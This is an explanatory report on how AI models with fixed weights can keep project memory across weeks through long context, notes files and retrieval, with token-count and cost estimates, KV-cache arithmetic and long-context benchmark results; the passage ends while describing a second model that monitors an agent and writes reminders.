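# Long context, research logs and retrieval as project memory for AI models with fixed weights

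## What does a model with fixed weights lack when a project lasts for weeks?

Project memory is what someone must know to continue a piece of work well: where it stands, which decisions led there and why, what failed, and the judgement that came from doing it. People carry most of this in their heads and keep notes for the details. The developers of a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, set its learned parameters, or weights, before they release it, and ordinary use does not change them. Anything the model learns about a project therefore has to stay in text it can read, either in the current session or in files that a person or program gives it later.

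### Weights, context and sessions

In pretraining, developers start with random weights and adjust them over an enormous body of text so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. After release, the weights stay fixed. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, points out that a user who praises an answer does not change them. It explains that if every piece of feedback changed the weights, malicious users could push the model towards racism, and well-meaning ones would probably wear away its earlier training.

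A model reads and writes in tokens, each roughly three-quarters of a word according to Addy Osmani's *Context Window*. To produce a reply, the model uses the tokens in front of it to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Its context window is the amount of text it can take into account at one time. Anthropic's *Glossary* compares the window to working memory and distinguishes it from the text the model saw in training. The reply also takes up room in the window, according to Anthropic's *Context windows*. Anthropic gives the limit of its flagship models as a million tokens, about three copies of *Moby-Dick*.

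The text in a model's context window can change its behaviour a great deal. If the window contains four lab notebook entries in a private shorthand, the model will usually write the fifth in the same shorthand, even though its weights have not changed. Researchers call this in-context learning, and OpenAI's GPT-3 first showed it on a broad range of tasks in 2020. A model's behaviour thus depends on both its weights and its context, and experience can affect later behaviour through either, as *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) explains.

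A session is one continuous run of a model, from an empty context window until that window is cleared. During a session, the computer also stores intermediate results for the tokens already read, so that the model need not reprocess the whole text at every step. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that these working states normally vanish when the run ends and only the weights persist. The next session therefore starts with the same weights and an empty window. The transcript may survive on disk, but it has no effect on the new session until the harness, the software that runs the model's tools and starts its sessions, loads it. In a post that VentureBeat quotes, Anthropic wrote that each new session "begins with no memory of what came before". Osmani's *Long-running Agents* repeats Anthropic's comparison to a software project whose engineers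 work in shifts and arrive each time with no memory of the previous shift. Some information can also be lost during a session, when the window fills up and the harness replaces its contents with a summary (compaction).

A larger window does not solve this by itself. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents (models that act over many steps, for example by running code), distinguishes the length of a task, the size of a model's window and the persistence of information in the whole system. Writers often conflate these, but they vary independently. A harness that summarises aggressively can complete a very long task with a small window, though it may lose an important detail. A system with an enormous window has no meaningful long-term memory if every session starts blank.

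### Monday of the third week

Suppose a researcher and an AI model are two weeks into a three-week experiment to test whether removing near-duplicate documents from a training set makes a small language model worse at arithmetic. On Monday, the researcher resumes work after a weekend off, and the model resumes in a new session.

To continue a project, a researcher and a model both need to know the state of the work. Suppose seven of twelve training runs have finished, one crashed on Saturday when a disk filled up, and four are still in the queue. The current data set is the fourth version, but invalid results from the second are still in the same folder. The researcher remembers the outline and can check the rest in a few minutes. The model can recover much of it by listing files and reading the queue, but nothing in the folder marks the old results as invalid unless somebody wrote that down.

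The model also lacks a memory of earlier decisions and the reasons for them. In the first week the pair chose to treat two documents as duplicates only above a similarity score of 0.9, because a cut-off of 0.8 had thrown out worked sums that share most of their wording. The 0.9 is in the code, but the reason is in the researcher's memory and a session that has closed. A model that sees the number without the reason may well "correct" it to 0.8, and no error message will appear.

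Failed attempts tend to leave even less behind, since people delete code that did not work. For example, doubling the batch size may have made training diverge, and a four-point gain may have come from test questions that had slipped into the training data. Without a record of these failures, a model starting a new session has no reason to avoid repeating them. Repeating the first takes a night of computing, but repeating the second could do more harm because it produces a false result that looks good.

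Over the weeks, the researcher also gains judgement. They learn that a two-point difference between runs with different random seeds means nothing in this experiment, that a loss curve which drops too fast in the first hour usually points to a fault in the filter, and that some ideas aren't worth a night of computing. Some of this, like the two-point rule, is easy to write down. The rest shows only when the researcher sees a new curve and suspects that something is wrong.

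Huang and colleagues apply a similar distinction from psychology to AI agents, separating episodic memory (particular events), semantic memory (facts and concepts) and procedural memory (skills). Failed attempts are episodic, and their example of an episodic record is a plan that failed because it lacked access keys. The state of the work is mostly semantic, and a decision with its reason is partly episodic and partly semantic. Judgement is closest to procedural memory, which people show more in what they do than in what they can recite, so it is doubtful whether a memory made of text can hold it.

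The researcher also has a biological advantage. According to Transformer, the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and with little overlap, while the neocortex, which works more like an artificial neural network, changes gradually. People forget too, but mostly a little at a time, and they form memories of the week's work without anyone having to decide which parts to save.

### Three places to keep experience

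For the model, somebody has to decide where its experience of the project goes. It can go in three places, which differ in ways that matter for the four parts above.

| | Context | External files | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| How exactly does it preserve experience? | Word for word, up to the limit of the window | Word for word, but only what someone wrote down | Loosely; new material mixes with everything learned before |
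| How long does it last? | Until compaction or the end of the session | Until someone changes or deletes the file | Until later training overwrites it |
| What does writing cost? | Almost nothing | Little: adding or editing an entry | A lot: further training or direct editing, then new tests |
| What does reading cost? | Space in the window and computation for every token | A search, plus the space that the retrieved passages take | Nothing beyond running the model |
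| Can a person inspect it? | Yes, as text | Yes, as text | Hardly |

The context is the easiest place to store experience, because whatever happens in a session is already there. Storing it there needs no training, and the model can use it on its next task, as Mirtaheri and colleagues note. But different experiences compete for space in the same window, and each token adds to the computation when the model reads the context.

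Saving notes to files does not enlarge a model's context window. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, for example, lets Claude create, read, update and delete files that persist between sessions, but their content still reaches the model only through the context. For the model to use the reason for the 0.9 cut-off on Monday, someone must have judged it worth writing down on Friday, and something must find that line. The model can read a short notebook in full. With a large store, the harness usually searches, often by turning each passage into a list of numbers (an embedding) that places texts of similar meaning close together, then fetching the passages nearest to the query. Huang and colleagues warn that such a search can return irrelevant passages, and that this noise tends to grow with the store.

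So a model can make mistakes in using a file even when the file's contents are exact. Chen and colleagues tested seven systems, including plain long-context models and systems that retrieve from a store, on a benchmark in which stored facts compete with one another. The systems averaged 27.9% accuracy, and performance fell further as later text revised the facts. The benchmark asked questions about stored facts, so it is indirect evidence at best about research work. Still, a project on the fourth version of its data set has this kind of revision in its notes.

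Developers can write experience into a model's weights in several ways. They can train the model further on new material while limiting changes to the weights that matter most for old skills. They can find the few weights that encode a single fact and edit those. Or they can distil a text into the weights, which means training the model to behave without the text as it did with it. Experience stored in the weights takes up no room in the context window, and the model can use it without searching.

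All of a model's knowledge shares the same weights, so training it on a new task can overwrite what it learned earlier. Research on neural networks showed this in 1989, and the problem is now known as catastrophic forgetting. One common precaution is to freeze the original weights and train only a small add-on, called an adapter. According to an article in Transformer, this works for small updates but poorly for larger changes of skill. On 27 October 2026 Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni of Google Research described a scheduled "sleep" phase, in which a model stops taking input while training moves what it picked up in use into new long-term weights. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, the method nearly eliminated forgetting in a test on a sequence of unfamiliar languages, but it is still research and not a shipped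 product.

Weights are also hard to inspect. Nobody can look up in them why the cut-off is 0.9 or delete a lesson that turned out to be wrong, and Chen and colleagues rank them as the hardest of the three stores to audit or correct. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) identifies the loss of certification as the main drawback of learning in deployment, ahead of computing time. Benchmark reports, security reviews and external sign-offs all refer to one exact released version, so they no longer cover a model that has since changed. This matters a lot to a company that serves millions of users, but less to a research group that trains a private adapter for one experiment when only its own members rely on the result.

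### Two meanings of "continual learning"

Much of the argument about these stores uses one phrase for two things. In the older and narrower sense, continual learning means that a neural network goes on changing its weights as new tasks arrive, without losing what it could do before. In the broader sense it means any lasting improvement from experience, wherever the experience is kept. The CLE Team, in *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of linked professional assignments, gives both definitions and fits them into one formula:

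(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the weights, s for everything the harness keeps outside them (notes, saved skills, records), e for the new experience, and U for the procedure that turns experience into an update. Continual learning in the narrow sense requires θ to change, but in the broad sense a change in s is enough. When the weights are fixed, only s can change. The team tested 17 combinations of model and harness, all with frozen weights, and called what it tested continual learning. *Learning on the Job* (2026) also uses the phrase in its subtitle for agents whose weights never change. A writer for Transformer takes the narrow view that learning happens when a model updates its weights, and says a chatbot that consults a database of old conversations "can't actually learn from its mistakes".

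In the example of the leaked test questions, the model records in a file on Friday that the four-point gain was false, and on Monday a new session reads the file and does not pursue the idea again. The model has learned in the broad sense but not in the narrow sense, so two people can agree on every fact of the case and still disagree about whether it learned. Some of the public disagreement about whether AI lacks continual learning, including the exchange between the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, is hard to follow without asking each time which sense the speaker means.

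Changing the weights is not enough either, because the changes have to last and build on one another. In the preprint *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors let a model with 27 billion weights edit some of them directly, with its training tools switched off. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that every editing session started from the original weights, so no gain built on the one before. It also found no independent replication. For a three-week project, a notebook that grows from day to day comes closer to continual learning than these edits do.

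The dispute is partly about definitions, but experiments can settle some of it case by case. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) objects to treating continual learning as a matter of managing context and preventing forgetting, and asks instead whether a model becomes more competent as the world around it changes. According to its results, some kinds of change require learning in the weights, while external scaffolding is enough for others.

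In research, the problem arises when work on a project resumes on Monday morning. How much of the state of the work, the decisions, failed attempts and judgement can a model with fixed weights carry across several weeks through its context and files? If some of this, most likely the judgement, can't be preserved in text, does that stop AI from automating AI research, or only make it slower and more expensive?

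## How much project history fits in a context window, and what does it cost?

In late 2026, the flagship models of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have context windows of about a million tokens. Estimates of how long a million tokens would last a working agent range from half an hour to several months, because people chose to record different things.

### From screenshots to notes

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, calculated how quickly an agent that uses a computer by looking at the screen would fill its context window. At 250 tokens per screenshot and two screenshots a second, the agent takes in 500 tokens a second and fills a million-token window in about 33 minutes. Ten million tokens would cover about five and a half hours, and ten billion would cover about eight months of continuous recording. Screens full of text may need more tokens per image, so the window could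 fill sooner.

In the other case, the agent keeps only text. Epoch assumes a person reads 30,000 tokens a day, about three papers, and thinks for six hours at the speed of speech, 125 words a minute. The thinking comes to 45,000 words, or 60,000 tokens. Epoch rounds the daily total of 90,000 tokens up to 100,000, which gives about 35 million a year. That assumes about 350 working days a year; 250 would give 25 million. But people often think faster than they talk, which would raise the estimate.

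Some estimates use a lower figure of 30,000 tokens a day, at which a window of 15 million tokens would hold 500 days. But that figure is only what Epoch allows for reading and excludes thinking. An agent could also keep only the lessons from its work. Suppose it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes after each. If it reserves half of a million-token window for the current task, the other half holds 50 days of notes. Each task might use 500,000 tokens, so the notes would be about 1/500 as long as the full record.

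| What the agent records | Tokens a day | Three weeks (15 working days) | How long 1 million tokens last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two screenshots a second for eight hours | 14.4 million | 216 million | 33 minutes |
| Everything read, plus thoughts at talking speed | 100,000 | 1.5 million | 10 days |
| Text at the lower daily figure | 30,000 | 450,000 | 33 days |
| Notes on lessons only | 10,000 | 150,000 | 100 days |

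### An estimate for a three-week experiment

These figures mostly describe a person's working day. A machine-learning project needs its own estimate because it also produces a lot of text that no person reads in full. One example is the experiment on near-duplicate documents, with its twelve training runs over 15 working days.

| Material | Assumptions for the full record | Full record | Assumptions for a trimmed record | Trimmed record |
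|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 20,000 lines at 10 tokens a line | 200,000 | The 4,000 lines that matter most | 40,000 |
| Training logs | 12 runs, 5,000 lines each, 40 tokens a line | 2,400,000 | 100 lines per run | 48,000 |
| Papers | 10 papers at 10,000 tokens | 100,000 | A 1,000-token summary of each | 10,000 |
| Discussion | 7,500 words (10,000 tokens) a day | 150,000 | 1,000 tokens of decisions a day | 15,000 |
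| The agent's reasoning, commands and their output | 200 turns a day at 1,000 tokens | 3,000,000 | 2,000 tokens of notes a day | 30,000 |
| Total | | 5,850,000 | | 143,000 |

The estimate of 10 tokens per line of code assumes a 40-character line and uses the rule of thumb in Anthropic's *Pricing* that a token is about four characters. Log lines use more tokens than lines of code because they are mostly numbers, and a run of 50,000 steps that logs every tenth step writes 5,000 of them.

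Estimates of a paper's length in tokens differ widely. Epoch's figure implies 10,000 tokens per paper, while Anthropic puts a 500-kilobyte PDF at about 125,000. Anthropic's examples all work out to one token per four bytes of file size, which includes fonts and figures, so Epoch's number is probably closer for the text alone. At 125,000 tokens each, the ten papers alone would overflow a million-token window.

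If the agent loads the code and papers at the start and keeps everything else as it arrives, it adds about 370,000 tokens a day and fills a million-token window late on the second day. Logs and the agent's own work make up 92% of the full record. Logging only every hundredth step would cut the total to about 3.7 million tokens, still far more than the window holds. The trimmed record fits easily, but someone has to decide which 100 lines of each log to keep, possibly before anyone knows which run went wrong.

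Using several agents at once makes the record much larger. According to TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’*, an Anthropic engineer had more than 1,000 agents write, test and review the code for a prototype operating system over eight days. If each agent had filled a tenth of a million-token window, their combined history would have exceeded 100 million tokens.

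### The KV cache

A long context takes up memory on the provider's chips. A language model is a stack of layers, and in each layer an operation called attention lets a token draw information from the tokens before it. Each layer computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. When the model writes a new token, each layer compares a third list, the new token's query, with the keys of all earlier tokens and blends their values, giving more weight to the more relevant tokens.

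The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows. They are the intermediate results that the computer stores during a session, in what engineers call the KV cache. Its size is:

size in bytes = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per value × tokens

The 2 is for one key and one value. Each layer runs several attention comparisons in parallel. The number of KV heads is how many separate sets of keys and values the layer keeps for them, and the head dimension is how many numbers are in each key or value. Each of those numbers usually takes two bytes.

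*miniLLM*, a hobby model with about 100 million parameters, has 12 layers, 4 KV heads and a head dimension of 64, so its cache needs 2 × 12 × 4 × 64 × 2 = 12,288 bytes per token. At its actual window of 1,024 tokens, the cache takes up about 12.6 megabytes. At a million tokens it would take up 12.3 gigabytes, more than the 8 gigabytes on the laptop graphics card its developer trained it on.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish these dimensions for their flagship models. Meta did for Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from 2024 with 80 layers, 8 KV heads and a head dimension of 128. Its cache takes 327,680 bytes per token, or 2.6 gigabytes for its full 8,000-token window. A million tokens would take 328 gigabytes. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 AI chips, has about 14 terabytes of fast memory, just under 200 gigabytes per chip. A million-token cache would not fit on one chip, and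 the whole rack could hold about 40 if it stored nothing else.

Developers can shrink the cache by letting several query heads share the same keys and values. miniLLM has 12 query heads but 4 KV heads, so its cache is a third of the size it would otherwise be. Developers can halve the cache again by storing each number in one byte instead of two, though this loses some precision.

Reading the text for the first time also takes a lot of computation. In ordinary attention, the model compares each token with all earlier ones, so a million tokens require about 500 billion comparisons for every attention head in every layer. Ten times as much text requires a hundred times as many comparisons. Some developers avoid this by having each token attend to only some of the earlier ones. Subquadratic, which sells such a model, reports in *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model*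 (2026) that its method needs 23 times less computation per layer than ordinary attention at 128,000 tokens and 575 times less at 4 million. The model starts to answer after about 10 seconds at a million tokens and 45 seconds at 4 million. These are the company's own measurements, though the saving should grow with length, given how quickly the number of comparisons grows in ordinary attention.

### What re-reading costs

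On each turn, an agent reads its whole context and writes a reply or a command. The harness runs any command and adds the output to the context. Because the agent rereads everything on the next turn, its early history is billed again each time.

Suppose each turn adds 1,000 tokens. The agent reads 1,000 tokens on the first turn, 2,000 on the second, and a million on the thousandth. In total it reads 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 1,000) = 500.5 million tokens, although its history is only a million tokens long. The total grows with the square of the number of turns, so half as many turns would cost about a quarter as much.

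Prompt caching makes this much cheaper. The provider keeps the KV cache between requests and charges less for text it has already processed. In the thousand-turn run, 499.5 million of the 500.5 million tokens are repeats. The prices below are in dollars per million tokens and come mainly from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup that draws on the companies' announcements and price pages. The last two columns give the input cost of the whole run.

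| Model | Window | New input | Cached input | Output | Run without caching | Run with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1 million | $8 | $0.20 | $40 | $4,004 | $110 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.05 million | $8 | $0.40 | $40 | $4,004 | $208 or more |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.05 million | $2 | $0.10 | $10 | $1,001 | $52 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 million | $3 | $0.15 | $15 | $1,502 | $78 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, from 1 December | 1 million | $4 | $0.20 | $20 | $2,002 | $104 |

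The Fable figure includes Anthropic's charge for storing new text in the cache for five minutes, which is 1.25 times the normal input price. Argon's cached price holds only if Google keeps the 95% discount reported in Eastern Eye's *Google is giving its newest AI model a million-token memory*. Output adds little to the cost. If the model writes 250 of the 1,000 tokens in each turn, Fable's output costs $10 for the whole run.

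Long requests can cost extra. According to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026), the GPT-6.2 Astra prices apply to inputs under 272,000 tokens, and the thousand-turn run passes that threshold after about a quarter of its turns. With the earlier GPT-5.4, OpenAI doubled the input price for the whole session once the input passed the same threshold, as *The million token models* explains. If it did the same for Astra, including for cached input, the run would cost about $416. Anthropic charges the same rate per token across the whole window for its larger models. It dropped its surcharge for long requests in March 2026, as the programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog.

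The price of cached input has fallen quickly. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (31 August 2026) lists cached input at $1.00 per million tokens for Fable 5 and $0.25 for its successor, Fable 5.1. The thousand-turn run would cost about $512 with Fable 5, $137 with Fable 5.1 and $110 with Fable 5.2.

Research tends to involve pauses long enough for a cache to expire. Anthropic keeps a cache for five minutes, or for an hour at a higher write price. If an agent with 500,000 tokens of history waits overnight for a training run, Fable 5.2 must process it all again in the morning, which costs about $5 instead of $0.10. One such delay a day hardly matters. But an agent that checks a run every ten minutes with a five-minute cache would pay the write price on every turn, and 1,000 such turns would cost about $5,005, more than without caching. The hour-long cache would reduce that to about $116.

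Editing earlier context can also undo the saving, because a token's keys and values depend on everything before it. If the agent corrects a status note at the top of its context, the provider has to reprocess everything after the note. Adding the correction at the end is cheaper, but the old note stays in the window and the model has to infer which version is current.

The agent can also clear its window more often. Over ten sessions of 100 turns, it reads about 50 million tokens in total, a tenth of what it reads in one session of 1,000 turns. Carrying 20,000 tokens of notes from earlier sessions into each one would raise the total to only about 70 million.

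For a single agent, the size of the context window is probably a bigger obstacle than money. Over the three-week experiment, 3,000 turns that each read a full million-token window from the cache would cost about $600 with Fable 5.2, far less than a researcher's pay for the same period. But most of the 5.85 million tokens the agent produced would not fit in that window.

### Have context windows kept growing?

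In 2025 Epoch AI calculated that the longest context windows had grown about 30-fold a year since mid-2023. Its data begin with an 8,000-token model from Google in May 2023 and reach 10 million tokens with Meta's Llama 4 Scout in April 2025. If growth had continued at that rate, the longest window in December 2026 would be nearly 3 billion tokens. The same rate applied to the one million tokens common among leading models in June 2025 would give more than 120 million by November 2026.

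The context windows of the leading models have barely changed. OpenAI offered a million tokens with GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and offers 1.05 million with GPT-6.2. Google's limit fell from 2 million tokens with Gemini 1.5 Pro in May 2024 to a million with all four Gemini 4 models. Anthropic caught up with the others in 2025, when it raised the limit of Claude Sonnet 4 from 200,000 tokens to a million.

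Smaller companies offer longer context windows. Subquadratic released its 4-million-token model on 2 December 2026. Mirendil (2026), a start-up that builds AI tools for research, says its model Fern holds up to 10 million tokens, enough for days of an agent's work. Access to Fern was still "coming soon" when EconoTimes' *Mirendil Raises $1 Billion to Broaden Access to AI Research Tools* (2026) appeared on 13 November. Even if Fern works as claimed, it only matches the length that Meta advertised for Llama 4 Scout 19 months earlier. A model's accuracy can also drop far below its advertised length. In Epoch's data, Scout fell below 80% accuracy once its input passed about 460 tokens.

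Cost seems to explain much of this. According to Epoch, Google DeepMind had a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that could read 10 million tokens but did not release it because it was too expensive to run. Anthropic said in March 2024 that its Claude 3 models could accept more than a million tokens, but it launched them with a limit of 200,000. In a model with the dimensions of Llama 3 70B, one user's KV cache for 10 million tokens would take up 3.3 terabytes, nearly a quarter of the fast memory in Nvidia's 72-chip rack.

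## How well do models use what is in a long context?

Even when a project's record fits in the context window, the model may fail to use it. Accuracy usually falls as the input gets longer, even well below the advertised limit, a decline often called context rot. The size of the drop depends on the task, so a single "long context" score is a poor guide to whether a model could handle a project.

### Finding facts

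In the oldest tests, the model must find one odd sentence hidden in a long document. The best known is the needle-in-a-haystack test of 2023, which is no longer useful for comparing leading models because they find the sentence nearly every time. OpenAI's MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) is harder. The model reads a long artificial conversation in which the user makes the same request eight times, such as for a poem on one subject, and must then reproduce a particular one of the eight replies. This requires telling similar passages apart, as a researcher must do with the logs of twelve similar runs.

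According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra scores 100% on this test at 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% at 512,000 to a million. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scores 91.5% and 73.8% in the same ranges. In *GPT-6 Astra*, Willison (2026) wrote that OpenAI "may have vanquished" a long-standing problem, though he had not yet tried the model and the scores are OpenAI's own.

Outside testers found lower scores for slightly older models. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models at eight lengths from 8,000 to a million tokens. On its version of the eight-reply test, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 85.0 out of 100 between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens but only 49.7 over the whole range. The average weights each stretch by its length, so the score between 128,000 and a million tokens works out at about 45. These numbers aren't directly comparable with Astra's, because *ATLAS* counts only exact matches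 and OpenAI ran its own tests.

A model should also notice when a fact is missing from its context. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), 26 models lost a median of 10.4 percentage points of accuracy when the documents grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, and most of them invented more answers about things the documents never mentioned. GLM 4.5 Air, a model from 2025, did so 3.4% of the time at 32,000 tokens and 12.4% at 128,000. If the researcher asks about a run with a smaller learning rate that the pair never tried, a model is more likely to make up a result when its window holds a longer history.

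Models have more trouble finding a fact when the question uses different words. A log may record only that a disk is 100% full, while the researcher asks why the eighth run crashed. NoLiMa, a 2025 benchmark, tests this by hiding a sentence that shares almost no words with the question. In *General Decision Models* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev (a model built to choose among fixed options) all lost accuracy on a version of NoLiMa as the text grew from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, which is less than 2% of a million-token window. On LongBench, an older set of document tasks, Jev's score fell from 93.5% at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to 74.5% at around 20,000.

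In a related ATLAS test, the model must name the passages in a large set that help answer a question. GPT-5.2 averaged 74.9 on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and 30.5 over the full range of lengths. Part of this drop comes from text the model never received, because its window holds only 400,000 tokens and the test software cuts the middle out of anything longer.

### Combining facts and keeping them current

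*CorpusQA* (2026) contains questions that a model can answer only by combining facts from many documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) scored 80.2 at 128,000 tokens and 50.7 at a million. MiniMax-M1 (2025) scored 11.6 at a million.

For newer models, the closest figures are the basic-skills scores in ATLAS. Each score is an average of the eight-reply test, a test of counting and combining scattered facts, and a test of tracing connections through a large graph. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

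| Model | Average, 8,000 to 128,000 tokens | Average, 8,000 to 1 million | Implied average, 128,000 to 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.4 | 78.6 | 77 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 77.2 | 76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.4 | 66.3 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 65.4 | 63 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 82.5 | 56.6 | 53 |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 lose about a seventh of their score beyond 128,000 tokens, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro loses more than a third. All five models accept about a million tokens, so this difference can't be seen from their advertised context windows.

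Length is only one thing that makes long-context tasks hard. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) kept its synthetic tasks at 128,000 tokens and made them harder in other ways. The models tested included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6. Several did well on the easier versions, but all of them scored much lower as the difficulty rose. A good score at 128,000 tokens therefore doesn't mean a model can handle 128,000 tokens of real project history.

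Some facts also change during a project. In BABILong, a 2024 test, a model reads book text with sentences about people moving between rooms scattered through it, then has to say where one person is. Only that person's latest move counts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev all lost accuracy on it between 4,000 and 16,000 tokens. The task is much simpler than tracking the data set's four versions in the example project. Chen and colleagues' test, in which later text revises earlier facts, is closer to that situation.

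Being good at finding facts does not guarantee that a model will remember conversations well either. GPT-5.2 was near the top of ATLAS on all three basic skills up to 128,000 tokens, but scored only 44.7 on recalling details from long simulated conversations. Language models wrote those conversations, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this may favour similar models.

### Acting on an early instruction

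In all these tests the model is asked a question, so it knows what to look for. During a project it often gets no such cue and has to remember on its own that something from the first week rules out what it is about to do.

*FronTalk* (2026) comes closer to this. A user asks for a web page and then requests changes over several turns, and the tests check whether the earlier requests still hold. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro coped fairly well with the length of the conversations, which easily exceeded 100,000 tokens, but they forgot earlier requests. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse as the conversation grew. On a sample of 12 dialogues, it could improve when it saw less of the history, even with a limit of 10,000 tokens, but it still did much worse than when it received all the requirements in one request. GPT-4o is from 2024 and the other two models are from 2025, so their scores are out of date, but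 the distinction between coping with length and remembering a requirement still matters.

*LOCA-bench* (2026) measures how well agents perform as their context grows from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. At 8,000 tokens most models solved more than 70% of the tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 96%. The gap in accuracy between models widened from about 32,000 tokens, and at greater lengths the leading models were two to three times as accurate as the open-weight ones. The more accurate models also tended to read more of what their tools returned, so some failures may come from agents that stop looking too early.

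Most scores for 2026 models on following rules given early in the context come from tests that do not vary the context's length. In one such test, τ²-Bench, an agent handles customer-service requests under a company policy that it receives at the start. When Meta AI ran the test, Opus 4.6 completed 66.2% of 278 tasks.

### Why accuracy falls

One cause is position. Researchers reported in 2024 that models use evidence at the beginning and end of a long text better than evidence in the middle. *General Decision Models* shows that this still happens on BABILong, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev all do worst when the key sentence is near the middle. Jev's accuracy in that case was 80.4%. This is a problem for projects because a decision from the second week sits in the middle of a three-week record.

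Distracting material is another cause. An agent's history contains old observations and failed attempts next to the facts it needs. *Weighted Memory Tree* (Dao, Kathalkar and Eaton, 2026) tested this by changing only what the agent could see of its history. One version saw all of it. Another arranged the history as a tree of tasks, scored each entry for usefulness, summarised finished branches and hid low-scoring entries. On 127 questions that required several steps of reasoning and research, three small models were on average 10 percentage points more accurate with the filtered history, and they processed 33% fewer prompt tokens. An agent that kept no history did much worse, and the tree without the usefulness scores gave no consistent gain, so the benefit came from choosing well what to show. The models had at most about 8 billion weights, and larger ones may ignore clutter more easily.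 But Epoch AI describes a similar problem in everyday use, where a model is influenced too much by its earlier mistakes in a long conversation and users start a new chat to get rid of them.

The attention mechanism itself suggests a third cause. For each new token, the weights that an attention head gives to the earlier tokens add up to 1. Suppose the relevant token's match score is higher than that of each of *n* other tokens by an amount Δ. Its share of the attention is then:

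share = e^Δ / (e^Δ + n)

With Δ = 10, the relevant token gets 69% of the attention among 10,000 other tokens but only 2% among a million. Δ would have to grow by about 4.6 to keep the share at 69%. The formula explains why the same fact can be harder to pick out of a longer text, but it does not predict accuracy, because models can learn sharper matches and have many attention heads.

Some ATLAS results fit this explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98.3 over the full range on a task that asks the model to label a new example after reading a large block of labelled ones. The useful material in that task grows with the text, whereas a project has only one line that explains the 0.9 cut-off, however long its history becomes. Code understanding also declined less than fact-finding, perhaps because many questions about code depend on a small part of it.

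Amodei told Patel in early 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that this kind of degradation may occur when a developer trains a model on short contexts and then serves it with long ones. In his view, developers only have to train at longer lengths and learn to serve them, and both are engineering problems.

Later scores give him some support. OpenAI's result on the eight-reply test at 512,000 to a million tokens rose by 22.5 points between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, but the company has not said how much of this came from training on longer texts. Models that accept the same length also differ greatly. In ATLAS, Opus 4.6 lost 8.5% of its overall score when the range grew from 128,000 to a million tokens, while the average model lost 24.3%. This suggests that something developers control has a large effect.

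But training length cannot explain why DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 get worse between 4,000 and 16,000 tokens, since models with such large windows have surely trained on texts that long. Training on longer contexts may also reduce performance. In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) trained small language models on 10 billion tokens of long books and varied only the context length. Scores on language understanding and multiple-choice questions rose until the context reached about 2,048 tokens and then fell. The ability to predict text peaked at about 8,192 tokens. The pattern was the same at all four model sizes, from 20 million to 750 million weights, even though training on longer contexts used more computation.

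Their explanation is that training stores less of an answer in a model's weights when the model can read that answer in the text. They tested this by fine-tuning Qwen3 models on questions in fields such as law and health. Models trained with relevant documents beside each question did better when the test included helpful documents, but worse when it included misleading ones or none.

These experiments tested the small models without long inputs, so they measured what the models knew without help, not how well they read, and they do not refute Amodei. They do suggest that a model trained to rely on its context will also rely on a bad one. In the example project, such a model could trust invalid results from the second version of the data set because they are in the window.

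### Reminders from a second model

Even when a fact is in the context, the model may not act on it. *Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this behavioural state decay. For example, an agent may read a requirement early on and break it later while fixing an unrelated bug, or see a command fail and try nearly the same command again. The term also covers cases where the fact has dropped out of the context window.

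The team at Meta AI added a second model that monitors the agent. Before every step, the second model reads the task description, the last eight messages and its own store of notes. The store holds facts about the task, a record of what the agent tried and what happened, and a status note that the agent never sees. The second model first adds, updates or deletes notes, then either writes a short reminder for the agent's next step or writes nothing. The agent's own instructions and tools do not change.

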